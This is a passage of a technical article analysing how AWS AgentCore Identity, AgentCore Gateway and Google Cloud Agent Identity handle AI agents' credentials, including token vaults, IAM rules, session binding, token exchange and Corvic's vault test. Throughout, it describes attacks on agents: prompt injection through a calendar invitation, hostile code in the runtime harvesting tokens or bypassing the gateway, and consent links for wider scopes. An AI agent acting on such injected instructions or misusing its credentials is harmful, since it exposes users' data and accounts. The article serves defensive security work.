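AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding* requires the confirmation in step 6, but AWS's blog post leaves it out. When Maria books another meeting, the agent can skip steps 4 to 6 if the vault has a working access token or refresh token for her.

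| Access token | Issuer | What it opens | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's | Cognito | The web application; also lets the agent obtain its own token | Web application and agent's code |
| The agent's, which AWS also calls a workload access token | AgentCore Identity | The vault, for one agent and one user | Agent's code |
| Google's | Google | Maria's calendar events | Vault, and agent's code from step 7 |

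In this example, all three access tokens pass through the agent's runtime. Maria's own token is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with Google, but anyone who copies it may be able to use the web application as Maria until it expires. In the sample set-up in AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth*, such a token lasts 60 minutes by default.

An agent on AgentCore Runtime may not need Maria's token. AWS's hosting service checks her token and obtains the agent's token before the agent's code starts. The developer can also have Maria's token passed to the code, which is useful when the code needs to know more about her.

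The agent's token separates users from one another. In the technical blog post *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity*, heeki sums up the design as an equation: the workload identity plus the user's incoming token gives the agent's token, which gives access to the outgoing token. If Maria's colleague Tom uses the same agent, his request produces a different token for the agent. The vault finds no Google token under Tom's ID and sends him to Google to consent for himself. If Maria starts using another agent for travel, it can't use the token she granted to the scheduling agent.

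This limits the damage from one bad request or one compromised agent. It doesn't stop hostile code inside the scheduling agent from collecting the Google token of each user whose requests the agent handles, because the code legitimately receives the agent's token for each user.

### When the user is only a name

To keep Maria and Tom separate, AgentCore Identity must determine which of them is making the request. In the calendar example, it identifies the user by combining the issuer and subject from a signed Cognito token, so the agent's code can't act for someone else simply by naming them.

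AgentCore Identity also has a call named GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId, which accepts a plain string such as "maria" and does no such check. AWS intends it for companies with their own system of user IDs and for developers who don't yet have an identity provider. If an application lets its users fill in the string, Tom can enter "maria" and the agent may receive her Google token. AWS tells companies to take the ID from an authenticated sign-in, log who supplied it and restrict who can set it.

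The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* lets an agent make this unverified call, although the same page recommends denying it in production when the application has signed tokens. For agents created since October 13, 2025, AgentCore Runtime gets the agent's token through a separate role that AWS manages, so many companies could remove the permission from the agent's own role. If they leave it there, code that takes over the agent could try other users' IDs. A company that needs the call can write an IAM rule limiting which IDs it accepts.

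### What the agent's code receives

The request in steps 4 and 7 is called GetResourceOauth2Token. AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token* lists four possible fields in the response: an access token, a link for the user to authorize access, the status of that authorization and an identifier for it. The response has no field for a refresh token or a client secret.

Most developers will probably not make this call directly. AWS's Python SDK has a decorator, `@requires_access_token`, which a developer places above a function. When the program calls the function, the SDK obtains the token and passes it in as an argument called `access_token`. The token is then an ordinary string in the program's memory, and the developer's code determines whether it reaches the model.

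In this sketch, `@tool` marks a function that the model can call:

```python
with_google_token = requires_access_token(
    provider_name="google-provider",
    scopes=[CALENDAR_EVENTS],
    auth_flow="USER_FEDERATION",
    on_auth_url=send_link_to_user,
    callback_url=CALLBACK_PAGE,
)

@with_google_token
async def add_event(title, start, end, *, access_token):
    ok = await insert_in_calendar(access_token, title, start, end)
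    return "Meeting booked" if ok else "Booking failed"

# Safe: the model supplies three details and reads a short reply.
@tool
async def book_meeting(title: str, start: str, end: str) -> str:
    return await add_event(title, start, end)

@with_google_token
async def fetch_token(*, access_token):
    return access_token

# Unsafe: the tool's result is the token, and the model reads it.
@tool
async def get_calendar_token() -> str:
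    return await fetch_token()
```

Both tools use the same vault, provider and annotation. With `book_meeting`, the token goes from the vault to the agent's code and then to Google, while with `get_calendar_token` it also enters the model's context.

A developer might give the model the token so that it can compose its own web requests. The token can also leak less obviously. If a booking fails and the code returns the whole request to help the model correct its mistake, the request's header may contain the token. One sample function in AWS's *Obtain OAuth 2.0 access token* avoids this by returning only a success message and a note that a token arrived.

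Even the safe version only keeps the token out of the model's context. If the agent runs model-written code in the same runtime, that code may be able to call `fetch_token` or make the AWS request itself.

### AWS's claim about long-term secrets

AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* says that separating storage from access helps ensure that agents "never have direct access to long-term secrets or refresh tokens". The claim is more accurate for some of the kinds of credential it covers than for others.

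AgentCore Identity stores refresh tokens, uses them to get new access tokens and never includes them in its response to the agent. AWS says they typically last about 30 days. Whether the vault has a refresh token depends partly on the developer. Google, for example, issues one only if the agent's code asks for offline access. Without one, the user has to return to Google when the access token expires.

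But an intruder who controls the agent can benefit from the refresh token without seeing it. While the vault has a valid one, AgentCore Identity returns a new access token without asking Maria. The intruder could therefore keep reading her calendar for weeks, as long as they kept control of the agent and nobody cancelled the access. The vault does prevent them from copying the refresh token and using it from another computer after the company has shut the agent down.

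The claim also fits OAuth client secrets if one considers only AgentCore's own responses. AgentCore Identity itself uses the client secret when it communicates with Google. With some identity providers, a company can avoid client secrets by using AWS's Private Key JWT option, in which the credential provider proves its identity with a signing key in AWS's key management service.

API keys are the clear exception. AWS's *GetResourceApiKey* describes a call that, when successful, returns a single field, the API key. The `@requires_api_key` annotation passes the key into a function, just as the other annotation passes an access token. An API key is often the kind of long-term secret that the claim rules out.

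AWS's *Add API key* tells developers that their code can refer to the stored key "without exposing sensitive information in your application". That is true of the source code, although the running agent does have the key. The code contains only the provider's name, so someone who finds it in a public repository doesn't get the key. Someone who has permission only to look up the provider's settings doesn't get it either, because the response in AWS's *GetApiKeyCredentialProvider* includes the key's location in Secrets Manager but not the key itself.

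The vault's separation of users doesn't help much here, because the key belongs to the provider and the agent receives the same one whether it is working for Maria or for Tom. Anyone who copies the key can use it until somebody replaces it at the outside service.

heeki points out that the API key field in these providers accepts any text, so developers can also store other secrets there, such as a database password. Because AWS allowed only 50 API key providers at the time, heeki suggests putting several secrets in one entry, and argues that this exposes nothing extra because the agent would have access to all of them anyway. That is true if a single agent needs every secret in the entry. But a second agent that uses the same provider and needs only a calendar key also receives the database password.

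### Permission to read the secret itself

AgentCore Identity stores API keys in Secrets Manager, which a program with the right permission can read directly. If an agent needs that permission to use GetResourceApiKey, it can also get the keys from Secrets Manager without going through AgentCore Identity.

Digital Cube's *AgentCore Identityに保存した API キーを利用するには、Secret Managerへのアクセス権が必要* (2025) ("Using an API key stored in AgentCore Identity requires access to Secrets Manager") describes an error that a developer at the Japanese company encountered with an agent running on AgentCore Runtime. The agent used `@requires_api_key`, and the call failed because the agent was not authorized to perform `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue`, the action that reads a secret. The developer fixed the error by adding that permission to the agent's role.

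AWS's documentation, however, suggests that an agent's own role doesn't need permission to read secrets. *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* has a column for extra permissions that a call may need, and lists none for GetResourceApiKey. The sample role for agents on AgentCore Runtime doesn't include permission to read secrets. Neither does *BedrockAgentCoreRuntimeIdentityServiceRolePolicy* (2025), which covers the separate role that AgentCore uses to obtain agents' tokens. When a company manages its own secrets, AWS asks it to let the AgentCore Identity service read them, which suggests that the service now fetches them.

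Of these sources, only the Digital Cube report shows an actual call, but it covers a secret that AgentCore had created. It is also about a year old, so AWS may have changed the behaviour since. A company can check how its own agents behave by removing the permission from a test agent's role and seeing whether the call still works.

If an agent does need the permission, the risk depends largely on which secrets the company lets it read. Digital Cube first shows a rule that covers every secret in the account, then recommends naming the particular secret where stricter control is needed. The first rule might let hostile code in the agent read the OAuth client secret for Google and passwords unrelated to agents, while the second exposes only an API key that GetResourceApiKey would have returned anyway.

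A company can also grant this access without noticing, by using a ready-made set of AWS permissions called BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess. According to AWS, anyone with these permissions can read, change and delete secrets whose names begin with "bedrock-agentcore", and can obtain an agent's token for an unverified user ID. That may be acceptable for a developer trying out the service, but granting the same permissions to a running agent's role would remove much of the protection the vault is meant to provide.

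### Who can widen an agent's access

Several people affect what Maria's agent can do. The developer chooses the OAuth scopes in the code, Maria consents to them, and an administrator decides which credential providers the agent may use.

In AWS's example, the code asks Google for the `calendar.events` scope. This covers Maria's events in general, so the agent could also move or delete meetings she never mentioned. GetResourceOauth2Token takes its list of scopes from the caller each time, so anyone who can change the agent's code can ask for more, such as access to her email. Google won't grant the additional access until Maria agrees, but a compromised agent can send her a new consent link during an ordinary conversation, and she may approve it without reading the requested scopes.

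An agent that works without a user has no such check. It uses the client credentials grant, and the outside service decides which scopes the company's client may have. An administrator of that service can widen those scopes without any change at AWS.

With IAM, an administrator can let the scheduling agent use the Google provider but not the payroll provider. An administrator can't use IAM to let the agent read Maria's calendar without also letting it make changes, because OAuth scopes for outside services aren't among the settings AWS says an IAM rule can test. To enforce that limit, the company has to restrict the client at the outside service, if the service allows it.

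The examples in AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* don't quite do what their title promises. They name the agent and the whole vault, but no particular provider. AWS's own IAM reference requires a rule for GetResourceOauth2Token to cover four things: the provider, the vault, the agent's workload identity and the directory that contains it. A company that wants to limit an agent to Google should name the Google provider, as in this rule with made-up names:

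```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "bedrock-agentcore:GetResourceOauth2Token",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:token-vault/default",
    "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:token-vault/default/oauth2credentialprovider/google-provider",
    "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:workload-identity-directory/default",
    "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:workload-identity-directory/default/workload-identity/scheduling-agent"
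  ]
}
```

The company should test such a rule before relying on it, because AWS's two pages list different requirements for it. The company should also check the agent's role for broader rules, since IAM combines all the permissions a role has.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes the agent requests | Developer | Anyone who can change the agent's code or run code in its place |
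| Scopes the agent gets for a user | The user, within what the outside service allows | The user, by consenting again |
| Scopes the agent gets for itself | Administrator of the outside service | The same administrator |
| Providers the agent may use | AWS administrator, through IAM | Anyone who can edit the IAM rules for the agent's role |
| Client or API key behind a provider | Whoever created the provider | Anyone with permission to update the provider |

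The last row is easy to forget. If someone replaces a provider's read-only API key with a more powerful one, every agent that uses the provider gains the new key's permissions, even though neither the agents' code nor their IAM rules change.

Some services also let the agent limit a token's audience. For example, when Cognito issues the token, the agent can name one resource server in its request.

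### Session binding

A link to Google's consent page works for anyone who opens it, which creates a risk in step 5 of the calendar example. Suppose Tom asks the agent for a meeting, receives a link and forwards it to Maria, who signs in to Google and consents. Without a further check, AgentCore Identity would store Maria's Google token under Tom's ID, because Tom started the request. The agent would then open Maria's calendar whenever Tom used it. AWS describes this as an accident, but an attacker could send Maria the link on purpose.

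Session binding is the check that prevents this:

1. When AgentCore Identity creates the link, it also creates an identifier for this authorization. Both are valid for ten minutes.
2. After Maria consents, AgentCore Identity sends her browser to a page in the company's web application, together with the identifier.
3. The application looks up who is signed in to it in that browser.
4. If this is the person who made the request, the application makes a call named CompleteResourceTokenAuth, with the identifier and that person's token or user ID.
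5. AgentCore Identity fetches the Google token and stores it.

In the example with Tom's link, Tom made the request but the application finds Maria signed in. So the application doesn't make the call, and Maria's token never reaches the vault.

AgentCore Identity can't do all of this alone, because only the application can identify its signed-in user. AWS tells developers to read the user's identity from the current browser session, typically through a cookie, rather than from a remote cache. A cache that records who started each request would return Tom's name here, so the check would pass when it should fail.

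AWS instructs developers to have the application compare the two people. But its sample code only reads the signed-in user's ID and passes it to AgentCore Identity, which presumably also compares them. A careful developer would still make the comparison in the application.

During local testing, AWS's starter kit runs the page and makes the call automatically. For an agent on AgentCore Runtime, the company has to build the page itself, because AgentCore Identity won't fetch the token without the call. If that page completed every request without checking who is signed in, the original problem would return.

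### Impersonation or delegation

AWS's developer guide says that AgentCore Identity supports an "impersonation flow" for agents acting for users, while a very similar passage in AWS's blog post calls it a "delegated authentication flow". Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation because only a delegation token names both the agent and the user.

Each term fits a different token in the calendar example. The agent's token represents both the scheduling agent and Maria, which makes it close to delegation, but only AgentCore Identity uses it. Google issues the token that reaches the calendar, and AWS describes that token as representing the human user. Google has no record of the agent's workload identity, so the token can't include it.

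Google can tell which registered client received the token, so it can distinguish the company's application from Maria's own browser, but not two agents that share a credential provider, because they also share the client. If one of them deletes a week of Maria's meetings, the company has to use AWS's logs to find out which one did it. A separate Google client and credential provider for each agent would let Google tell them apart and let the company block one at Google without blocking the other. AgentCore can also obtain a token for a user through an on-behalf-of exchange, if the outside service's authorization server supports it.

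## AWS AgentCore Gateway and credentials added outside the agent's code

An agent that uses only AgentCore Identity gets an access token or API key from the vault and attaches it to each request itself. AgentCore Gateway, another AWS service, can do this for the agent. The agent's code names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the gateway adds the credential and sends the request.

Most of the gateway's settings keep the credential for the calendar, database or other system out of the agent's runtime. The agent still needs a credential for the gateway itself. Someone who steals the gateway credential can't read the other credentials, but can use them through the gateway for as long as it accepts their requests.

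### One tool call through the gateway

A company connects its systems to the gateway, which presents them to agents as MCP tools. AWS calls each connected system a target. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes the gateway as a single entry point, so an agent can use many targets with one address and one credential.

Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, has connected Google Calendar to a gateway, along with GitHub and Slack. If Maria's company did the same, her booking would work like this:

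1. The model asks for the tool that creates calendar events and supplies a time, a title and a guest list.
2. The agent's code sends this call to the gateway with a token that names Maria.
3. The gateway checks the token's signature and, depending on its settings, the audience, the scopes and the client that requested the token.
4. The gateway finds the target that provides the tool and the credential provider that an administrator chose for it.
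5. The gateway gets Maria's Google token from AgentCore Identity. If the vault has none, Maria receives a link to Google's consent page.
6. The gateway attaches the Google token and sends the booking to Google.
7. Google replies to the gateway, which passes the result to the agent's code. The code adds it to the model's context.

The two requests look roughly like this, with made-up names:

```
Agent's code to the gateway
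  Authorization: Bearer TOKEN_FOR_GATEWAY
  tool: create_event
  start: Tuesday 10:00

Gateway to Google Calendar
  Authorization: Bearer TOKEN_FOR_GOOGLE
  start: Tuesday 10:00
```

The agent's code writes the request to the gateway but has no access to the request the gateway sends to Google. Model-written code that runs alongside the agent's code and searches the runtime can therefore find the gateway token but not the Google token.

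The gateway makes the same calls to the vault that the agent would otherwise make. If a company writes its own role for the gateway, AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* tells it to include permission to get a workload access token, to ask the vault for the credential and to read the underlying secret in Secrets Manager. These permissions are safer on the gateway's role, because the model's code doesn't run there. But the company also has to remove them from the agent's role, or hostile code could skip the gateway and ask the vault directly. That would be easiest with an API key, because it isn't tied to a user.

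A target can also expose the gateway's credential to the agent. If an internal service copies the whole request into its error messages, the gateway may return the credential as part of the result. A company can attach a response interceptor, a small program that inspects replies before they reach the agent, but the company has to write the inspection code itself.

### The credential the agent still needs

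AWS's *Set up inbound authorization for your gateway* describes two ordinary ways for an agent to prove its identity to the gateway. The agent can send a JWT from the company's identity provider or sign the request with its AWS credentials through IAM.

The JWT is a bearer token, so a thief who copies one that names Maria can use her tools from another computer until it expires. Some agents instead hold a client ID and client secret and request a new token for each session. *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, an AWS article reposted by the University of Hong Kong's HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes such an assistant at a stage of its plan when any client that can sign in may call any tool on the gateway. A thief who copied the assistant's client secret could use every company system connected to the gateway until somebody replaced the secret, even though, as the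 article points out, the credentials for those systems never leave AWS.

With IAM, the agent signs each request with a secret key but doesn't send the key, so someone who intercepts a request doesn't get it. Hostile code in the runtime can still sign new requests and may be able to copy the key.

Either theft is less serious than the theft of Maria's Google token, because the thief can make only the calls that the gateway offers. If the company connected just the tools for finding free time and creating events, the thief couldn't delete her meetings, even though the Google token allows deletion. The thief's calls also pass through a service where the company can log and block them.

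The company can narrow access further with the checks described in AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, which limit who may connect, which tools they may call, which MCP operations they may use and what values they may send. For example, a request interceptor could refuse any booking with a guest from outside the company, which would have stopped the malicious invitation described earlier from adding an outsider to Maria's meetings.

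AWS also offers a policy engine that compares each call with written rules. According to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, the engine has one mode that only logs its decisions and another that enforces them. If a company tests its rules in the first mode and never switches to the second, calls that break the rules will be logged but not blocked.

The gateway also has two modes that check less. In "authenticate only" mode, it accepts any request with a valid AWS signature, regardless of the sender's permissions. In "no authorization" mode, it doesn't check the sender at all. If a gateway in this mode adds an API key to each request, anyone who finds the gateway's address can use the key without seeing it. AWS warns against both modes unless another component controls which calls are allowed.

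### What the gateway can attach

The choice of outgoing credential depends partly on the target. AgentCore Gateway supports six main types for tools and agents:

- an MCP server
- a web service described in OpenAPI, a common format for documenting web services
- a service described in Smithy, AWS's own format for the same purpose
- a Lambda function, which is a small program that AWS runs on request
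- a stage in Amazon API Gateway, an older and separate AWS product for publishing web services
- another agent on AgentCore Runtime

The table combines AWS's list of supported options with what the design implies for the agent's code.

| Outgoing option | Targets that support it | Does the agent's code hold the credential that reaches the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's service role | All six | No |
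| Client credentials | MCP, OpenAPI, Smithy, AgentCore Runtime | No |
| User consent (authorization code) | MCP, OpenAPI | No |
| Token exchange | MCP, OpenAPI | No, but it holds the token that the gateway exchanges |
| API key | MCP, OpenAPI, API Gateway stage | No |
| Caller's IAM credentials | AgentCore Runtime | Yes, in effect; the gateway signs as the agent |
| Token passthrough | AgentCore Runtime | Yes |
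| No authorization | MCP, OpenAPI, API Gateway stage | There is no credential |

The API key option is the biggest improvement over AgentCore Identity alone, which gives the key itself to the agent's code. The gateway instead puts the key in a header or the URL of its own request.

A shared key doesn't identify who is using it, even when it is hidden from the agent. Classmethod notes that AWS's ready-made Slack connection relies on an API key, so the key doesn't show Slack which user is making a request. Classmethod connected to Slack's own MCP server instead.

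The service role has the same problem with AWS systems. The gateway uses one role for every target with this setting, and AWS calls the role's permissions "the upper bound" for what any authorized caller can do. If a company puts a room-booking function and a payroll function behind one gateway, the role must be able to run both, so an agent that only needs to book rooms might also reach payroll unless a policy prevents it. AWS recommends separate gateways for systems that differ in sensitivity, and minimal permissions for each role.

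With token passthrough, the gateway forwards the incoming token unchanged, so the agent's code already holds a token that works at the target. AWS recommends this for trials and for connecting existing agents, but prefers token exchange in production. Its documentation contradicts itself on how to set up passthrough. The page on outgoing credentials requires "authenticate only" mode, while the page on incoming credentials rules that mode out because an AWS signature carries no token to forward, which makes more sense.

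An agent behind the gateway also has less influence over scope. With AgentCore Identity alone, the agent's code lists the scopes it wants in each request. AWS's *Specify the authorization type and credentials to access the gateway target* describes setting the scopes in the target's configuration, along with the grant type and extra settings such as the audience. An attacker who takes over Maria's agent can't use the gateway to request access to her email as well. Someone with permission to edit the target could add that scope, and the change would affect every agent that uses the target.

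None of these limits help if the agent can bypass the gateway. For targets on AgentCore Runtime, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime targets* explains how to make the target accept requests only from a particular gateway. For other targets, the company would need its own way to refuse direct requests.

### Exchanging an employee's token

AWS introduced on-behalf-of token exchange on April 30, 2026, in 14 AWS regions. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), developers previously had to send users through a separate consent flow for each system. With the exchange, a user who has signed in to the agent does not have to go through any further consent screens.

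AWS illustrates this with an HR application in which each employee can see only their own pay and benefits. Mike, who manages identities, registers the application as a credential provider. Bob adds a tool to the agent that calls the application. Sarah, an employee, then asks for her benefits summary:

1. Sarah signs in to the agent, which receives a token that names her. The HR application wouldn't accept this token, because it is for a different audience.
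2. Bob's tool asks AgentCore Identity for a token for the HR application.
3. AgentCore Identity presents Sarah's token to the authorization server, which returns a new token that names Sarah and is valid only at the HR application.
4. The application checks the new token and returns Sarah's records.

If another employee asks about Sarah's pay, the HR application receives a token naming that employee and refuses.

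In this version, AgentCore Identity gives the new token to Bob's code at the end of step 3. The exchange limits what the token can do but doesn't hide it from the code. If Mike and Bob put the application behind AgentCore Gateway instead, the gateway requests the exchange and keeps the new token. Hostile code in the agent would then have only Sarah's original token, but it could still use that token to ask the gateway for her HR records.

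Sarah also has less control over her benefits information than Maria has over her Google calendar. Once Mike has registered the HR application, any employee who can sign in to the agent can reach the application through it. Nobody asks Sarah whether the agent may read her benefits. That is reasonable for a company's own HR system. AWS recommends the exchange for services in a "single trust domain", meaning that the authorization server must trust the system that signed the user in. Google has no particular reason to accept a token from Maria's employer, so her calendar still needs a consent screen.

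Identity providers also differ in how they perform the exchange. Some use the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, while Microsoft Entra uses a related grant from RFC 7523. AgentCore Identity supports both.

### TravelBot and the audience claim

An agent that serves several companies carries more risk, because a mistake can expose one customer's data to another. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a repost of an article by three AWS employees, works through the example of TravelBot, a booking assistant with two customers, Acme and Globex. Each customer has its own booking service and its own Okta authorization server. A third Okta server signs users in to TravelBot.

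TravelBot could use a single powerful account and add the user's name to each request. The booking services would then have to trust TravelBot completely, and an attacker who took it over could make requests in the name of any user at either company, an example of the confused deputy problem.

TravelBot could also forward the user's own token. Both booking services would then have to accept a token meant for TravelBot, and a malicious service at Acme could take the tokens it received and use them at Globex.

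With token exchange, each booking service gets a token made for it. When Alice from Acme asks to see her bookings, the gateway has AgentCore Identity exchange her token at Acme's authorization server. The claims change as follows:

| Claim | Alice's token for the gateway | New token for Acme's booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer ("iss") | TravelBot's sign-in server | Acme's authorization server |
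| Audience ("aud") | The gateway | Acme's booking service |
| Subject ("sub") | Alice | Alice |
| Client ("cid") | The application that got the token | AgentCore's client, called the delegate |
| Scopes ("scp") | Sign-in details and use of the gateway | Read and write bookings |
| Alice's permissions ("authorized_scopes") | None | Read bookings |

If someone presents the new token at Globex, Globex's service rejects the request with a 401 error before any booking code runs, because the token's audience claim contains Acme's address. Two earlier steps also restrict the audience: the gateway's Acme target always requests Acme's audience, and Acme's authorization server refuses to issue a token for an audience it doesn't recognize.

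This prevents a token from being reused at the wrong company, but it may not prevent the agent from requesting a new token there. Suppose a malicious instruction leads the model to call Globex's booking tool while working for Alice. The gateway would send her token to Globex's authorization server, which also trusts TravelBot's sign-in server. Nothing in the published settings appears to stop Globex's server from issuing a token for Alice with Globex as its audience.

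Globex's data should still be safe in that case, because the booking program looks only for records filed under both the company and the name in the "sub" claim. Alice has no bookings at Globex, so the search finds nothing. The same rule prevents her from reading a colleague's bookings at Acme.

Alice may only read bookings, but her new token lists both reading and writing under "scp" because, during an exchange, Okta doesn't use her group membership to remove scopes she shouldn't have. TravelBot therefore has Okta calculate her real permissions and list them in a separate claim, "authorized_scopes". The booking program checks that claim and refuses to create a booking. If it checked only "scp", every read-only user could make changes.

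The audience claim also does not stop the model from misusing a tool that Alice is allowed to use. AWS re:Post gives the example of an email summarizer that deletes important messages instead of archiving them.

#### Credentials in the TravelBot design

TravelBot's tokens are bearer tokens. Okta can bind a token to a private key held by the client, but AgentCore Identity passes on tokens that belong to another client, whose key it doesn't have. The post on HKU SPACE AI Hub therefore tells developers to turn binding off, and acknowledges that a thief can use a stolen token until it expires.

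The post recommends short-lived tokens to compensate. Its sample token lasts one hour, which is long enough to copy many bookings. The post also suggests using the longest lifetime that security allows, so that the gateway can reuse tokens and make fewer requests to Okta. Each company will have to decide between shorter token lifetimes and fewer requests.

AgentCore Identity authenticates to Okta with the delegate's client secret. The post calls this the most sensitive credential in the system, because a thief could use it to get tokens in any user's name. That seems somewhat overstated, since the thief would also need each user's signed token, which is part of the exchange request. But the agent's runtime holds these tokens, so a thief who had the secret and controlled the agent could get booking tokens for everyone who used it. The post recommends a separate delegate for each customer,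 though its list of components includes only one.

The new token also identifies the agent less precisely than AWS's announcement suggests. AWS says an exchanged token carries both the user's identity and the agent's. In TravelBot, the "cid" claim identifies the delegate, and the settings stop AgentCore Identity from sending a separate token for the agent. If two agents used the same gateway target, Acme couldn't use the token to tell them apart.

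### Corvic's test of its own vault

AWS's documentation doesn't show that a hostile program in the agent's runtime would fail to get the credentials. Corvic AI has published a test of this for its own product, which has a similar design.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes Corvic Security Vault and two experiments on it. All five researchers work for Corvic. The vault stores each credential in a connector, along with the address of the service the credential is for. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to the stored address, Corvic's platform adds the credential on the way.

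The researchers ran both experiments on September 27, 2026, in the isolated environment where Corvic runs agents' Python code. One experiment had a single connector for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and the other had a single connector for FRED, a source of economic data. The researchers wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand.

The test needed two kinds of control. One, a positive control, checks that the connector works, because a program with no network access would also leak nothing. The test code requested the signed-in user's identity from GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned the correct user. The platform must therefore have added the credential.

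The negative controls tested whether the credential went anywhere else. The code sent requests to three public services that echo whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential. It also sent a request to OpenAI's service, which returned a missing-credential error.

The code then searched its environment for credentials. It found 20 environment variables, none of which looked like a secret. It checked 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, and none existed. It also tried the internal addresses where Amazon's and Google's clouds provide credentials to programs, and got no answer within six seconds.

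| What the probes tested | Probes | As expected |
|---|---|---|
| The credential goes only to the connector's own service | 5 | 5 |
| No secret in the process's environment | 2 | 2 |
| No secret in the usual files | 2 | 2 |
| No disclosure to unrelated services | 2 | 2 |
| The code can't see the credential | 2 | 2 |
| No access to cloud credentials | 2 | 2 |
| An authorized connector works | 1 | 1 |
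| Total | 16 | 16 |

The FRED connector failed because it was configured to send its key in a header, while FRED expects the key in the web address. FRED replied that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, and no credential leaked. The total of 16 out of 16 doesn't mean that everything worked, because the "connector works" row includes only the one probe that passed.

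The failure also weakens the FRED experiment a little. The researchers never saw that connector's credential reach its service, so only the GitHub experiment shows a credential being used while hidden. AgentCore Gateway could fail in the same way, since an administrator has to choose whether each API key goes in a header or in the web address.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the highest possible score is 25.

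| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the runtime | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |

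Indirect prompt injection means hostile instructions in something the agent reads, such as the invitation in Maria's calendar. Its score falls only to 12 because the attacker wants the agent to misuse a tool and doesn't need the credential. An over-privileged connector has more permissions than its task requires. Its score falls only from 20 to 15, the highest of the eight scores with the vault in place, because the token keeps the same permissions when it is stored there.

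The order of these scores is sensible, but the numbers are the researchers' judgements. They rank the threats but don't measure the distance between them, so a fall from 20 to 4 doesn't mean that the vault removes 80 percent of the risk. The researchers also didn't attack an agent with prompt injection. They suggest running an established set of such attacks as the most valuable next step.

Sixteen failed attacks would be weak evidence of security even if they were a random sample of all possible attacks. If a fraction *p* of attacks succeeded, the chance that 16 random ones would all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.17, so the usual 95 percent confidence limit would allow roughly one attack in six to work. Corvic's researchers chose the 16 attacks themselves, so even this limit doesn't apply. An attacker also needs only one method that works, and would look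 for ones the tester had left out.

Kenney and colleagues say they didn't test whether a redirect could carry the credential to another address, whether an attacker could capture a token while the platform was renewing it, or what happens when a connector's own service becomes malicious. They searched for secrets by looking for familiar patterns, which could miss a key in an unusual format. They also make no claims about encryption, the separation between customers or the completeness of the logs. They describe their work as a functional check and call for independent penetration tests.

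Their results cover one version of one product with two connectors, in an account that Corvic set up. They don't show how AgentCore Gateway behaves, because AWS wrote different software and its customers choose different settings. A useful test of AgentCore Gateway would need to try the weak points in its design, such as an agent role that can still read secrets, a target that repeats request headers in its error messages, and a Globex tool called on Alice's behalf.

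## Google Cloud Agent Identity

Google Cloud's Agent Identity service gives each agent its own identity and binds the agent's access tokens to a private key, so a token should work only for someone who also has that key. The Entra tokens that Compass Security tested were bearer tokens, as are the tokens in AWS's TravelBot design, so a thief can use them from any computer.

This protection covers Google Cloud's own services, such as its file storage and databases. For other services, Google keeps API keys and users' tokens in a vault much like AWS's. In most cases the agent's code still receives them in a form that anyone could copy and use.

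### One identity for each agent

Software on Google Cloud traditionally runs under a service account, an account for programs instead of people. Several programs can share one service account, and a developer can download a long-lived key for it. Anyone who finds that key in a code repository can act as the account until somebody disables the key.

Google Cloud describes Agent Identity as a replacement for this arrangement. Agents don't share an identity by default, nobody can impersonate an agent identity, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. Google names each agent using SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. With made-up numbers, the scheduling agent's name might be:

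```
spiffe://agents.global.org-111122223333.system.id.goog
  /resources/aiplatform/projects/444455556666
  /locations/us-central1/reasoningEngines/scheduling-agent
```

The name contains the company, project, region and agent. Google also gives the agent an X.509 certificate, a signed file that links this name to a public key. The certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically. The agent holds the matching private key.

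A stolen credential does less damage under Google's design than under Microsoft's, because each Google agent has its own key. The credential on a Microsoft blueprint can give access to every agent made from that blueprint.

An agent's identity also ends when the agent is deleted. If Maria's company deletes the scheduling agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent gets a new identity and none of the old agent's individual permissions. The old permissions stay in the company's rules, where they have no effect, until an administrator removes them.

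### How Google checks a bound token

When a browser opens a secure website, normally only the website proves its identity. With mutual TLS (mTLS), the program making the connection proves its identity too. It presents a certificate and signs data from that connection with its private key. The key never crosses the network, and an eavesdropper can't reuse the signature on another connection.

Suppose the scheduling agent needs a list of meeting rooms from Cloud Storage, Google's file store:

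1. The agent's code asks Google for an access token, and Google returns one tied to the agent's certificate.
2. The code opens an mTLS connection to Cloud Storage, presents the certificate and proves that it has the private key.
3. The code sends its request and the token over this connection.
4. Context-Aware Access, Google's system for checking the circumstances of a request, compares the token with the certificate.
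5. If they match and the agent has permission to read the file, Cloud Storage returns it.

Google's client libraries normally handle the token and the connection, so the developer writes only the request for the file.

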